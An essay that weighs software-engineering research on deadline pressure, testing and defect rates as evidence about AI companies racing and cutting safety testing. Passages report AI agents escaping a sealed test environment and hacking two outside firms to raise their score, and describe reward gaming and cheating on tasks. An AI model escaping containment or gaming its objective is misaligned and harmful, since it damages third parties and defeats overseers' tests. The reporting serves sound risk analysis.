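# Deadline pressure and defect rates as evidence about racing dynamics in AI development

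## What does software deadline research have to do with an AI race?

Schedule pressure is a shortage of time relative to the work to be done. Software engineers have long complained about it, and since the 1980s researchers have studied how it affects the programs they write. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence (AI). Several companies compete to release the most capable AI models, and many people who follow the field fear racing dynamics, in which rivals' speed pushes each developer to spend less time or effort on safety than it otherwise would. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) state the usual form of this fear, that a race creates pressure to deploy systems before anyone has tested them adequately.

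People turn to software research because the claim about AI racing concerns deadlines and testing. AI companies are software companies, with engineers, code, testers and release dates. The literature on ordinary software is fairly large. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, a systematic review by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), covers 102 papers.

There is little direct data on how AI companies test their models. Much of what the public knows comes from the companies themselves or from press reports, such as one in 2025 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had shortened its testing. Outside testers see only what the companies choose to show them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.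 This gives testers little reason to publish how many days each company allowed them for testing.

### Defects, tests and releases

*Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for an entry-level exam set by the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), distinguishes between errors, defects and failures, which people often lump together as "bugs". A person makes an error, and the error leaves a defect in the product, which is a fault that can make it behave other than intended. The defect may later cause a failure, though some defects never do. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of at least £50, but a programmer writes "more than 50" in the code. The defect causes no failure until a customer orders exactly £50 of goods and is charged for delivery. The syllabus lists time pressure among the causes of human error, along with complexity, tiredness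 and poor training.

Testing covers the ways people look for defects and judge quality. The most familiar kind is running the program on chosen inputs and comparing what happens with what should happen. Except in trivial cases, nobody can test everything, so testing can reveal defects but can't prove that none remain. An escaped defect is one that testing missed and that reached users. Once someone finds a defect, somebody still has to trace its cause and fix it, which also takes time.

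Code review catches some defects earlier. At Google, an engineer uploads a proposed change to a review tool, where another engineer reads it and comments. The author revises the change until the reviewer marks it "looks good to me", and only then can it join the rest of the code. Google's engineers acknowledge that review slows new code down, but also that without it many of them would cut corners, for instance by leaving some tests unwritten and promising to write them later. That would be a shortcut, a deliberate and usually hidden reduction in quality made to meet a date. The unwritten tests would be technical debt, meaning work on code left undone or done badly that somebody must finish or fix later.

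A release makes a version of the product available to its users. Someone first has to decide whether the product is ready, based partly on test results.

AI development has its own versions of these. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer normally runs a safety evaluation, which tests what harm the model could do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network, whether it cheats when a task is too hard, or whether a persistent user can talk it into helping with a crime. The testing window runs from when testers get the model to the decision to release it. The company reports its safety tests in a system card (some companies call it a model card), which it publishes with the model. The company writes the card, so readers learn about the tests it ran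 and chose to report.

### A chain of five claims

The argument from software deadlines to AI danger runs as follows:

1. Rivals' releases tighten a company's own dates.
2. Tight dates reduce testing or invite shortcuts.
3. More faults escape.
4. In AI, the escaped faults include dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.
5. Those faults cause harm.

Any of these claims could be false, and the argument depends on all five. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8^5). Software research can help show how tight deadlines affect testing and how many defects testing then misses, but not whether AI companies race each other or how much damage a faulty model does.

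There is at least good testimony that AI companies are racing. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. Formal models of AI races analyze variants of this situation. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes a financial pressure as well. It reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and needed a steady supply of better models to justify the price.

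The signatories wanted government to step in, so they had some reason to stress how little their employers could do alone, though they also know those companies from the inside. A bigger difficulty is that deadlines can be tight without any rival. A company with no competitors could promise a model for March and still be training it in April. Kuutila and colleagues list outside business deadlines as one of many causes of time pressure, along with poor estimates of the work, staff shortages and late changes to what the customer wants.

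A company with a tight deadline can protect testing by moving the date, dropping a feature, hiring more testers or starting testing sooner. Testing is vulnerable mainly because it comes last, so delays in earlier work leave less time for it. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. A race would have that effect, but Chan attributed the short windows to access being voluntary, and a company that owes outside testers nothing can give them three days whether or not it has rivals. Liability also gives a company a reason to keep testing when it is late, if it expects to pay for the harm its model does. Mills notes that some people, including President Trump, cite civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products.

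If testing does shrink, more faults will probably escape, though how many more depends on what the team drops. Defects tend to cluster in a few parts of a program, according to ISTQB, and a test repeated many times gets worse at finding new ones. A team may therefore miss few extra defects if it drops its stale tests and focuses the rest on the worst components, but it could miss many if it drops whatever was last on the schedule.

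Findings about software faults apply more directly to some AI risks than to others. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause. Misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people wanted, is quite close to an ordinary defect. For example, a system might find a way to score well on a task that follows the letter of the instructions but defeats their purpose. Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, fits less well, because a model that writes excellent malware for a criminal may be working just as designed. The fault is in the safeguards, or in a failure to measure the ability before release, so that nobody knew safeguards were needed. Grey and Segerie also describe systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, which more testing for faults would do little to reduce because they could come from models that work perfectly well.

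The last assumption in the chain is that harm comes after release. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its AI agents had broken out of the sealed environment used to test their hacking skills. To get a better score, they then broke into the systems of at least two other firms, Modal Labs and Hugging Face. Axios also reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that release to the public is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests. If Hobbhahn is right, an extra month of testing just before release would come too late to prevent that harm. Haste would still matter at earlier stages, for instance if it made the company less careful in building the environment that the agents escaped from.

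### More faults made, fewer faults found

Haste can do damage in two ways. People in a hurry may make more faults, and they may find fewer of the faults they have made. The number that escape depends on both:

escaped defects = defects made × (1 − share found before release)

In an invented example, a team makes 100 defects and finds 90 percent of them, so 10 escape. If haste leads the team to make 120 defects and testing stays as good, 12 escape. If the team still makes 100 but finds only 80 percent, 20 escape. If both change, 24 escape. When testing starts out good, a modest decline in testing lets more defects through than a modest rise in mistakes does. With testing unchanged, the team would have to make twice as many defects for 20 to escape instead of 10.

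When a team rushes, extra mistakes increase the number of defects that testers report, but weaker testing reduces it. A badly rushed product can therefore have fewer reported defects at release than a careful one.

Researchers build both effects into computer simulations of software projects. In one model that Kuutila and colleagues describe, excessive schedule pressure increases the errors people make and weakens their reviews. In another, based on interviews, developers under pressure work harder but start to skip code reviews, documentation and tests of individual pieces of code. The modellers chose these assumptions, so they show what experts expect and are not measurements.

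The idea that rushed teams miss more defects carries over to AI more easily than the idea that they create more. A programmer's mistake puts a defect into a program, but developers don't write dangerous abilities into a model by hand. Grey and Segerie argue that such abilities arrive with general improvement, since a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself. A slower company's model would probably end up with much the same abilities, but the company would have more time to notice them. Haste could still add faults where people make choices by hand, such as in the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

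### Three theories of pressure

To explain what hurry does to people, software researchers have borrowed three theories from psychology.

The speed-accuracy trade-off is the tendency for faster decisions to be less accurate. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the evidence on choices back to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. The standard explanation is that people gather evidence gradually and decide once they have enough, so a faster decision rests on less evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the mathematics for problems such as deciding whether a batch of goods contains too many defects to accept. Imagine an inspector who examines one item at a time and updates the odds that the batch is good. If she waits for odds of 20 to 1 before accepting,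 she will be wrong about one time in 21. If a deadline makes her settle for 4 to 1, she will finish sooner but be wrong one time in five. Many of the laboratory experiments concern choices that take a second or less, so they apply to a project of several months only by analogy, but the inspector's task is very similar to a safety tester's.

The Yerkes-Dodson law, in the form that most software researchers use, holds that pressure improves performance up to a point and then harms it, giving an upside-down U curve. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) recounts the original experiment, in which Yerkes and Dodson used electric shocks to train mice to tell a light box from a dark one. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks always produced faster learning. A medium shock worked best only when the task was hard. From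 the 1950s, psychologists left out the easy-task result and kept only the upside-down U.

The law's original form distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, and that distinction matters for testing AI models. Running a standard set of questions through a model is routine, and a deadline might not harm it. Working out what an unfamiliar model could do that nobody has yet thought to test is hard, and the original law predicts that performance on hard tasks starts to fall at a lower level of pressure. The single curve leaves out this difference. It also fits almost any result unless someone says in advance where the peak lies, because a rise in quality can be explained by placing the team below the peak and a fall by placing it above.

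In the challenge-hindrance model, the effects of pressure depend on its kind as well as its amount. Challenges are demanding but energising and give people a chance to achieve something, while hindrances, such as constant interruptions or poor equipment, just get in the way. Horan, Nakahara and colleagues (2020) note in *A Review of the Challenge-Hindrance Stress Model* that researchers usually classify deadlines as challenges in advance, without asking the people who face them. When researchers did ask, people experienced time pressure as both a challenge and a hindrance, to a similar extent. Support for the model's predictions is also mixed, though somewhat better for task performance than for strain.

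So the same release date might motivate a team that thinks it can finish in time and demoralise one that knows it cannot. Outside testers of AI models are often in the second situation. Axios reported that many of them share a single, usage-capped connection to the model with other testers. They hit the cap before they can run a large or thorough evaluation, however motivated they are.

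## Does schedule pressure raise defect rates in software?

The psychological theories conflict on how haste should affect quality, so the next evidence to consider is the records of real projects. There are fewer of these than the size of the literature suggests.

Kuutila and colleagues made the fullest collection of research on time pressure in software work. They searched two databases of academic papers for phrases such as "schedule pressure" and "deadline pressure", followed the references and citations of eleven key papers, and looked at 5,414 sources. They kept papers that were mainly about time pressure or had evidence on it, including papers that treat deadlines as one variable among many. Of the 102 papers they kept, only 12 analysed company records across several projects. The rest included surveys, experiments, case studies, position papers and 19 papers describing something the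 researchers built, such as a simulation model.

The shortage matters because researchers tend to rely on opinion instead. Mantyla (2014) complained that many studies of time pressure capture only how people perceive its effects, or the researchers' own negative beliefs about it. The few studies with other kinds of data had more varied results.

### Nine papers to three

Kuutila and colleagues tabulated the papers that measured outcomes and tested them statistically, leaving out questionnaires. By their count, pressure reduced quality in nine papers and improved it in three. It made work faster or cheaper in seven, did so only up to a point in two, and made work slower or more expensive in two. They concluded that pressure reduces quality, though they suspected this was simply because people under pressure spend less time on the work.

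The count of nine to three includes three papers twice, because each reported both a decline and an improvement in quality. It also leaves out Hale and colleagues, whose result leaned slightly towards better quality, and *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), which found no significant effect. If each of the table's 13 papers is counted once, six show only a decline, three show both, one leans slightly towards improvement, one found no significant effect and two did not measure quality.

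Some of the results are also very weak. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if pressure made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Kuutila and colleagues counted results regardless of their p-value, reasonably arguing that many papers at 0.06 would add up to solid evidence. But this also included results at 0.4, which are close to no evidence.

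Four of the nine are experiments, in which people did short tasks against the clock. The other five use company data.

### What the company records show

The study that comes closest to the question is by Agrawal and Chari, in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, from 2007. They collected 37 projects from four outsourcing firms, nearly all of them business applications, and counted the defects that escaped to the customer and came to light in the first three months of use. They measured pressure as the share that management cut from the team's own estimate:

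schedule pressure = (team's estimate − management's deadline) / team's estimate

If a team asks for ten months and gets eight, the pressure is 0.2.

Pressure made no significant difference to the number of escaped defects. Only the size of the program did, and a project with 1 percent more code had about 0.3 percent more defects. All four firms were rated level 5, the highest level, on the Capability Maturity Model, a scale of how disciplined a firm's development process is. Agrawal and Chari concluded that a process this disciplined weakens the influence of most things that usually affect a project, including pressure.

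That may be right, but their sample could hardly have revealed a moderate effect. They had defect counts for only 31 projects, and management had accepted the team's estimate in 21 of the original 37. Because their model used logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, they entered a tiny cut of 0.1 for those 21 projects. In a project of 300 days, this gives a pressure of about 0.0003. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from there to a 10 percent cut is more than three times the distance from a 10 percent cut to a 50 percent cut. The model therefore mostly compared projects that had some cut with projects that had none, and provided little evidence about deep cuts.

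Hale and colleagues studied a much larger sample, several hundred projects at a company rated level 3 on the successor to the same scale. Kuutila and colleagues report that the projects in this sample with expedited schedules did not have more defects than the others. With so many projects, a large effect would probably have shown up, so I give this null result more weight than the one from the level 5 firms.

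It only compares expedited projects with the rest, though, and a company may well expedite the jobs it expects to be easy.

Nan and colleagues used the same formula for pressure on projects that an information technology firm ran between 1984 and 1994. They found a U-shaped curve for the time taken, with projects running slowest when pressure was very low or very high. Projects finished fastest when management cut the team's estimate by 55 percent, and took the least effort when it cut the estimate by 74 percent. On these figures, a team that asked for a year would finish soonest with a deadline of about five and a half months, and would do the least work with a deadline of about three months. Either the teams padded their estimates heavily or the curve is unreliable. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small.

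They had predicted that pressure would not affect quality, and took the lack of a significant effect as support. This is weak support, since a small sample will miss many real effects. Their measure of quality is a bigger problem, because a rushed team that tests less will score better. They divided the lines of code by the number of defects found in the last rounds of testing before the customer accepted the product.

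Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, studied the subject again using 66 projects from a much larger firm. This time they found the U-shaped curve for budget pressure but, contrary to their prediction, not for schedule pressure. They thought that clients' involvement might have reduced the benefits of a tight schedule.

Nan and Harter used quality as a control when explaining time and effort, so their study offers only a raw correlation between quality and schedule pressure, and its direction is unclear. Kuutila and colleagues write that quality correlated positively with schedule pressure (0.51) and negatively with budget pressure (−0.51), which sounds as if tight schedules went with better software. Yet their table lists the same result as evidence that schedule pressure harms quality. In 2003, a higher quality score meant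 fewer defects per line. The table has the sign backwards if Nan and Harter kept that scale, but is right if they switched to defects per line. Either way, the correlation doesn't account for size or complexity, so it would be poor evidence and is best left out.

Langer and colleagues studied 530 projects and found that schedule pressure raised costs and lowered client satisfaction, even after they allowed for project size. Clients may have been unhappy about faults, but also about late delivery or a large bill. This is the only company study in the table in which pressure made projects more expensive. Kuutila and colleagues wrote to Langer and colleagues to ask why, but got no reply.

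In a 2010 study of projects with teams spread over several sites, Cataldo found that the expected number of defects was 47.1 percent higher at the highest level of pressure than at the lowest. Cataldo had no direct measure of deadlines and instead used the variation in how many change requests a project completed each month, on the assumption that an uneven workload meant some months were rushed. But if some of those requests were for repairs, a busy month may be one in which people had just found many defects, so the defects could have caused the rush.

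In 2011, Cataldo and Herbsleb studied a single project with 1.5 million lines of code and 1,195 features. Each extra week of work on a feature was associated with a 0.8 percent lower likelihood that the feature would fail when developers integrated it with the rest of the program. At that rate, ten extra weeks would correspond to a likelihood about 8 percent lower. Time spent is a rough measure of pressure, since a small feature that took two weeks may not have been rushed.

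The studies that recorded shortened schedules found no clear rise in defects. Two other studies did find a clear rise, but they inferred pressure from something other than a shortened schedule.

| Study | Sample | Measure of pressure | Measure of quality | Quality under more pressure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Chari | 31 projects | Cut in team's estimate | Escaped defects | Slightly worse | 0.4 |
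| Hale and colleagues | Several hundred projects | Expedited or not | Defects | Slightly better | 0.4 |
| Nan and colleagues | Small, number not given | Cut in team's estimate | Lines of code per defect found in testing | No clear change | Not significant |
| Nan and Harter | 66 projects | Schedule pressure | Defects relative to size | Direction unclear | Below 0.01, correlation only |
| Langer and colleagues | 530 projects | Schedule pressure | Client satisfaction | Worse | Below 0.01 |
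| Cataldo | Hundreds of projects | Uneven monthly workload | Defects | Worse | Below 0.01 |
| Cataldo and Herbsleb | 1,195 features | Weeks spent on a feature | Integration failures | Worse with less time | Below 0.01 |

### Technical debt before release dates

Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia (2025), in *Racing Against the Clock*, studied 371 releases of eight large open-source projects with regular release dates. For each day, they ran the latest version of the code through SonarQube, a tool that scans for untidy or fragile patterns and estimates how many minutes it would take to fix them all. They used this estimate as their measure of technical debt, plotted how fast the debt grew between one release date and the next, and sorted the plots by shape.

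In four projects, debt tended to grow faster as the release date approached. For Home Assistant, GitLab and Ansible, at least half of the plots were valley-shaped, with growth slowing after one release and picking up again before the next. For Kubernetes, 74 percent of the plots had a single hill that peaked close to the deadline. The other four projects did not show this pattern. Django's hills peaked in the middle of the interval, Jenkins's plots were most often flat, nearly half of Eclipse's fitted no category, and Go's had a mix of shapes.

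Edbert and colleagues suggest that mature projects cope better with deadlines, since the four without the pattern are the oldest. They also suggest that large teams cope worse, since the four with the pattern have the most contributors. But age and team size split the eight projects into the same two groups, so we can't tell which of the two matters, or whether either does. Release schedules don't explain the difference, because the paper lists monthly releases for Home Assistant, GitLab and Django alike.

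Technical debt could grow faster before a deadline because developers write more code, rather than because they work more hastily. In GitLab, the number of changes spiked in the week before 63 percent of deadlines, and in Home Assistant before 53 percent. If people write twice as much code of the same quality, they will add about twice as much debt. Edbert and colleagues did not divide debt by the amount of code, because ratios can cause statistical problems, so their figures can't separate worse code from more code.

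Technical debt also differs from defects, since untidy code may work perfectly. Bug reports are a closer measure. In Home Assistant, issues labelled as bug fixes spiked in the week after 69 percent of deadlines. Escaped defects could explain this, but so could many people installing a new version at once and reporting old faults along with new ones. In GitLab, bug reports mostly spiked before the deadline, when developers were integrating their work. Edbert and colleagues found no evidence of causation and describe the link between deadlines and technical debt as a potential correlation.

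### The "four times" claim

Steve McConnell gave a far larger figure in *Software Quality at Top Speed* (Software Development, 1996). He wrote that products developed under excessive schedule pressure have up to four times the normal number of reported defects after release.

The sentence has a superscript "2" citing a source, but the reading list at the end of the article is not numbered. The most likely source is *Assessment and Control of Software Risks*, a 1994 book by the software consultant Capers Jones, which McConnell cites elsewhere in the article for a survey of about 4,000 projects. "Why This Book Was Written", the introduction to *Rapid Development*, a book on the same subject, also cites a 1994 work by Jones for the statement that excessive schedule pressure occurs in about 75 percent of large projects and close to 100 percent of very large ones.

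McConnell doesn't say how many projects the figure is based on, what counts as excessive, or what the normal number of defects is. "Up to" also makes four the worst case, not the typical one.

Jones liked to compare the most and least successful projects, as he did in a later article. Of about 250 projects, roughly 25 met their targets for schedule, cost and quality, while about 175 had major delays or overruns or were never finished. Comparing extremes is a good way to find warning signs, but if the fourfold figure came from a similar comparison, it would overstate the effect of pressure on an average project.

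Project size could account for some of the difference too. If nearly all very large projects are under excessive pressure, comparing pressured projects with the rest partly compares very large projects with smaller ones. Agrawal and Chari's estimate implies that a program 100 times as long has about four times as many escaped defects at any given level of pressure (100^0.3 ≈ 4).

Defects could also cause schedule pressure. McConnell reports that Jones's survey found that poor quality was one of the most common reasons for schedule overruns. A project full of defects misses its dates, and then managers put pressure on the team. Records of such projects would show pressure and defects together even if the pressure caused no defects.

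None of this proves the figure wrong. It is probably a fair description of some very bad projects, but it doesn't justify assuming that a tight deadline quadruples the defects in an ordinary one.

### Why the simulations agree

Simulation models agree far more than the field data do. In their review, Kuutila and colleagues list 14 models of schedule compression and give an effect on quality for six of them. Quality falls in all six, which they count as further support for the conclusion that pressure reduces quality.

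But the modellers built this effect into their models. Abdel-Hamid's early model, for example, has a rule that schedule pressure raises the error rate, so running the model can't test whether it does. The six models also aren't independent. Abdel-Hamid co-authored another of them, and Ruiz and colleagues based theirs on earlier models.

Simulations are more useful for working out what follows if the assumption is true. Van Oorschot and colleagues modelled a real project that had suffered from schedule pressure and found that a later due date would have reduced the total work. This result was not obvious in advance, because it depends on how much time the team spent on mistakes and overwork.

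Modellers' assumptions have failed empirical checks before. Most of the models assume that compressing a schedule increases total effort, but in 1987 Jeffery found in 47 projects that effort could rise or fall. Kitchenham then compared the two main schools of thought, which disagreed about what happens when a schedule gets longer, and concluded that the assumptions behind both were probably invalid. Later company studies mostly found that projects under pressure took less effort. Mukhopadhyay and Kekre, for example, found this in 58 manufacturing process-control software projects (p = 0.0001).

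Kuutila and colleagues suggest that the models and the field data could both be right, but over different periods. A team that skips work saves effort during the project but adds to maintenance after the project's records have closed. The same may apply to defects, since three months of customer reports will miss a fault that takes a year to surface.

### How large could the effect be?

For moderate pressure at a reasonably well-run company, the field data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 50 percent more defects. The top of this range is Cataldo's 47 percent, which compares the most pressured projects with the least pressured. If the effect compounds evenly, half that difference in pressure would add about 21 percent (√1.471 ≈ 1.21).

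A small drop in the share of defects that testing catches could produce an increase of this size. Suppose again that a team makes 100 defects and finds 90 of them before release. If the testers found 85 instead, escaped defects would rise from 10 to 15, close to the 47 percent increase. Escaped defects would quadruple if the testers found only 60. Dropping whole stages of testing might cause that, but none of the company studies found an increase close to fourfold.

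The least data exists for projects under the most severe pressure. More than half of Agrawal and Chari's projects had no cut in their schedule, and firms are unlikely to offer researchers data on their worst projects first. A fourfold increase in defect rates under extreme pressure therefore remains possible. Some cuts to AI testing time may be that extreme. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks, and going from three weeks to three days, for example, is a cut of 86 percent.

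## What happens to testing and code review when time runs short?

Company records include defect counts but seldom show what testers and reviewers did differently on rushed projects. In experiments, researchers set the deadline and count the defects people find. The measured effect of time pressure depends heavily on whether they count total defects or defects per hour.

Effectiveness is the number or share of the defects present that a person finds. Efficiency is the number found per hour. Suppose a file of 800 lines contains ten defects. One reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, takes four hours and finds six defects, or 1.5 per hour. Another reads 800 lines an hour, takes one hour and finds three. The second reviewer is twice as efficient but misses seven defects instead of four.

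These invented figures are close to real ones. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, cite a study by Kemerer and Paulk in which reviewers who read fewer than 200 lines an hour found 56 to 66 percent of the defects, while those who read more than 800 found 29 to 33 percent. A manager who looked only at efficiency would prefer the fast reviewers, but effectiveness matters more to users because they have to live with the defects that reviewers miss.

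### Five hurried testers against one patient one

Mäntylä and Itkonen ran an experiment with 130 students on a software testing course in Finland. The students manually tested one part of the text editor jEdit, where the researchers had planted 24 defects. In the first year, 79 students had two hours each in a supervised classroom. In the second year, 51 students worked alone for as long as they liked, and took 9.87 hours on average.

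The hurried students worked for a fifth of the time but found two-thirds as many defects, an average of 7.58 each compared with 11.28 for the others. Per hour, the hurried students found 3.79 and the others 1.14. Some of that gap would probably appear without any pressure, because testers tend to find the easy defects first and then slow down. The editor also had defects of its own, which brought the known total to about 54. Both groups missed most of these, and the average unhurried student missed nearly 80 percent.

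Different people find different defects, so Mäntylä and Itkonen also calculated how many distinct defects a group would find if its members worked separately and pooled their reports.

| Group | Total hours | Distinct defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unhurried tester | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| 2 hurried testers | 4 | 12.1 |
| 5 hurried testers | 10 | 19.3 |
| 5 unhurried testers | 49 | 25.4 |
| 10 hurried testers | 20 | 25.8 |

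Five hurried testers found 71 percent more defects than one unhurried tester, for about the same total effort. Much of that gain may come from the extra people rather than the time pressure. When both groups had five testers, the unhurried group found 32 percent more defects.

Biffl and Halling had earlier found that, without a deadline, splitting up the work made almost no difference. Three people who read a requirements document for two hours each together found 22.5 percent of its defects, and one person who read for six hours found 21 percent. Mäntylä and Itkonen suspect that a real deadline would have changed this, though the two studies also used different tasks, and people reading the same document may find more of the same defects than people exploring a program.

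There are other reasons for caution. The two groups came from different years of the course. The unhurried students reported their own hours, which may include breaks. The hurried students also tested a second part of the editor, which would have given them some practice if that session came first.

About 82 percent of hurried testers' reports described real defects, compared with 73 percent for unhurried testers. But groups of testers produce many duplicates, and only 42 percent of the reports from five hurried testers were both valid and new. Someone has to sort through the rest, usually late in the project, when time is shortest.

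A company with little time for testing could make up for some of the lost effectiveness by using many independent testers at once. Adding people would help much less when outside testers of AI models share one connection with a usage cap.

### A milder kind of pressure

In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues had 54 students read the written requirements for a cash machine and an online shop, list the defects in them and outline test cases. To avoid comparing different students, the researchers had most of them work once with time pressure and once without. In the pressured session, they multiplied each student's marks by a number that fell as the student took longer: 1.8 for five minutes, 1 for 45 and 0.2 for 85.

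Under pressure, the students found 4.32 defects on average, compared with 4.77 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). They found more defects per hour (5.90 compared with 4.32). Their test cases took less time and scored about the same (23.6 compared with 23.5). Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that moderate pressure for a short time is worthwhile on simple, well-structured tasks.

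That conclusion is reasonable for efficiency, but the experiment doesn't show that pressure was harmless. The confidence interval for the effect on defects found ranges from a medium-sized decrease to a small increase. A second test, which adjusted for which document the students had read, gave a p-value of 0.068. Mäntylä and colleagues also counted defects without rating their severity, so hurried students could have missed the worst ones without the results showing it.

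Students who spent longer found more defects, but those who felt more rushed did not find fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues took this to mean that pressure reduced effectiveness only by shortening the work, not by making people less capable. If so, giving testers more time would help them find the missed defects, but reducing their stress would not. However, the experiment was worth only 3.6 percent of the course marks, so the students had less at stake than an engineer who is holding up a product launch.

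Mäntylä and Itkonen cite an experiment by McDaniel in which 179 professional auditors, like the students, became more efficient but less effective under time pressure.

### Work that people cannot speed up

Topi and colleagues found no gain in efficiency when they gave students less time to write database queries, which are instructions for retrieving particular information. The time limits ranged from 4 to 21 minutes. Kuutila and colleagues calculated that students with tighter limits wrote no more correct queries per minute. These students also wrote fewer correct queries in total, though the evidence for this was stronger for simple queries (p < 0.001) than for complex ones (p = 0.13). Topi and colleagues explained that the students "did not have good mechanisms for accelerating their work".

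Even the longest limit was too short for some students, so the experiment compares more pressure with less and has no group without pressure.

Mäntylä and Itkonen attribute the difference from their own results to the kind of task. Testing is a search, so a tester in a hurry can skim, try fewer inputs and still find some defects. Partial work is worth little on a query, which is a problem to solve.

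Testing an AI model involves both kinds of work. Sending the model many harmful requests to see which ones it answers is mostly a search. Working out why it keeps failing at a hacking task it should be able to do is more like writing a query. A tester who runs out of time to find the cause may wrongly report that the model lacks the ability.

Hurry could also change which tests people write. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. According to research that Mäntylä and Itkonen cite, people are four times as likely to write a test that should confirm their expectation as one that might refute it. At the online shop with free delivery from £50, a tester might try an order of £60, see that it works, and never try one of exactly £50.

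Edbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which Salman and colleagues asked 42 graduate students to write test cases with or without time pressure. The students favoured confirming tests, and time pressure did not notably increase this bias, though a sample of 42 could easily miss a moderate increase. Students showed the bias even without time pressure, so extra time alone would probably not remove it.

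### Which work goes first

Everyone in these experiments had to do the task, but people in a company can skip it when they are short of time. Researchers have mostly asked developers what they skip and have not recorded the order in which they skip it, so the evidence is better for listing what gets skipped than for ranking what goes first.

Code review may suffer most when time runs short. Kuutila and colleagues describe a survey of 226 people at companies in several countries, in which time pressure was the most common obstacle to software reviews and came up 75 percent of the time. Interviewees also repeatedly mention cutting back on unit tests, which check individual pieces of code. Developers interviewed by Cao and colleagues said that under pressure they wrote fewer unit tests and largely ignored refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does. Documentation suffers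 too. In a survey by Tang and colleagues, lack of time or money was the most common reason for not recording why a team had chosen a design.

Developers also tend to stop pair programming, in which two people write code together, when a release is near. Plonka and colleagues studied 31 developers at four companies and found that pairs split up to get more done. Cao's interviewees thought pairs were more disciplined than individuals and less likely to cut corners. The developers who split up were therefore giving up a safeguard against shortcuts as the temptation to take them grew.

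On release day, customers will notice a missing feature at once, but they won't notice skipped testing or review unless it lets through a fault that affects them. Deadline pressure seems to affect a program's design less than it affects testing and review. Engineers in a survey by Nugroho and Chaudron rated deadlines as the least important of several reasons why code departed from its design, and in 27 percent of responses they said deadlines never had this effect.

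Verner and colleagues traced the failure of six of eight projects to overly aggressive delivery dates, which led teams to skip quality checks. A study of failures can't show how often teams skip the same checks without their projects failing.

### The telecom study

The most detailed attempt to trace individual defects to their causes comes from Lucent, a maker of telecom equipment. *Classification and evaluation of defects in a project retrospective* (Leszak, Perry and Stoll, 2002) describes a project in which 180 people worked for 19 months on optical network equipment. The software had about 900,000 lines of code, half of them new. Engineers went back over a sample of 427 defects and recorded what had contributed to each.

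The engineers named time pressure as a factor in 40 percent of all defects. The figure was 70 percent for algorithm defects, where the program computes something wrongly or too slowly, but only 17 percent for functionality defects, where a required function is missing or wrong. Algorithm defects made up about a third of all defects, so they account for roughly 60 percent of those the engineers linked to time pressure.

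The engineers also blamed inadequate reviews more often for algorithm defects (75 percent) than for functionality defects (30 percent), and for 48 percent of defects overall. This fits the idea that people in a hurry skimp on reviews and leave difficult logic unchecked. But Leszak and colleagues did not report how often the same defect was attributed to both time pressure and inadequate reviews.

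Kuutila and colleagues call time pressure the root cause of 40 percent of the defects, which is a little too strong. The engineers could name several causes for one defect, and they also blamed individual mistakes for 33 percent and lack of knowledge about the system or its use for 31 percent. Removing the time pressure would have prevented at most 40 percent of the defects.

The figures also depend on the engineers' memory and judgement. The defects were about a year old on average, and the engineers spent 19 minutes on each. Different engineers often reached different conclusions about the same defect, although the team checked for inconsistencies and corrected some of them. The only other project-level causes on the form were a management mistake and a fault in another product, and an engineer might well have preferred blaming the schedule to accusing a manager.

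The mix was different among defects that reached customers, of which only 14 percent were algorithm defects and 68 percent were functionality defects. If pressure contributed to each kind as often as it did among defects found before release, it played a part in only about a quarter of the defects that reached customers. Integration and testing caught most of the algorithm defects, the kind most often linked to haste.

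Repairs to other defects accounted for 30 percent of the escaped defects, compared with 5 percent of defects overall. Leszak and colleagues suggest that the rush at the end of the project may be the cause. A hurried repair is particularly risky because little time is left to test it.

Leszak and colleagues also graded 70 software components by how fully their teams had completed the required reviews and unit tests before handing them over. The 27 components that fell below the minimum standard did worst, and 40 percent of them had more than 50 defects. Components that met every requirement did not differ significantly from those that met most of them. This suggests that a team can safely be a little less thorough but cannot safely skip the basic checks. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the grade also depended on how many known problems were still unsolved at the handover.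 A difficult component could also have both more defects and less time for reviews.

### What protected quality

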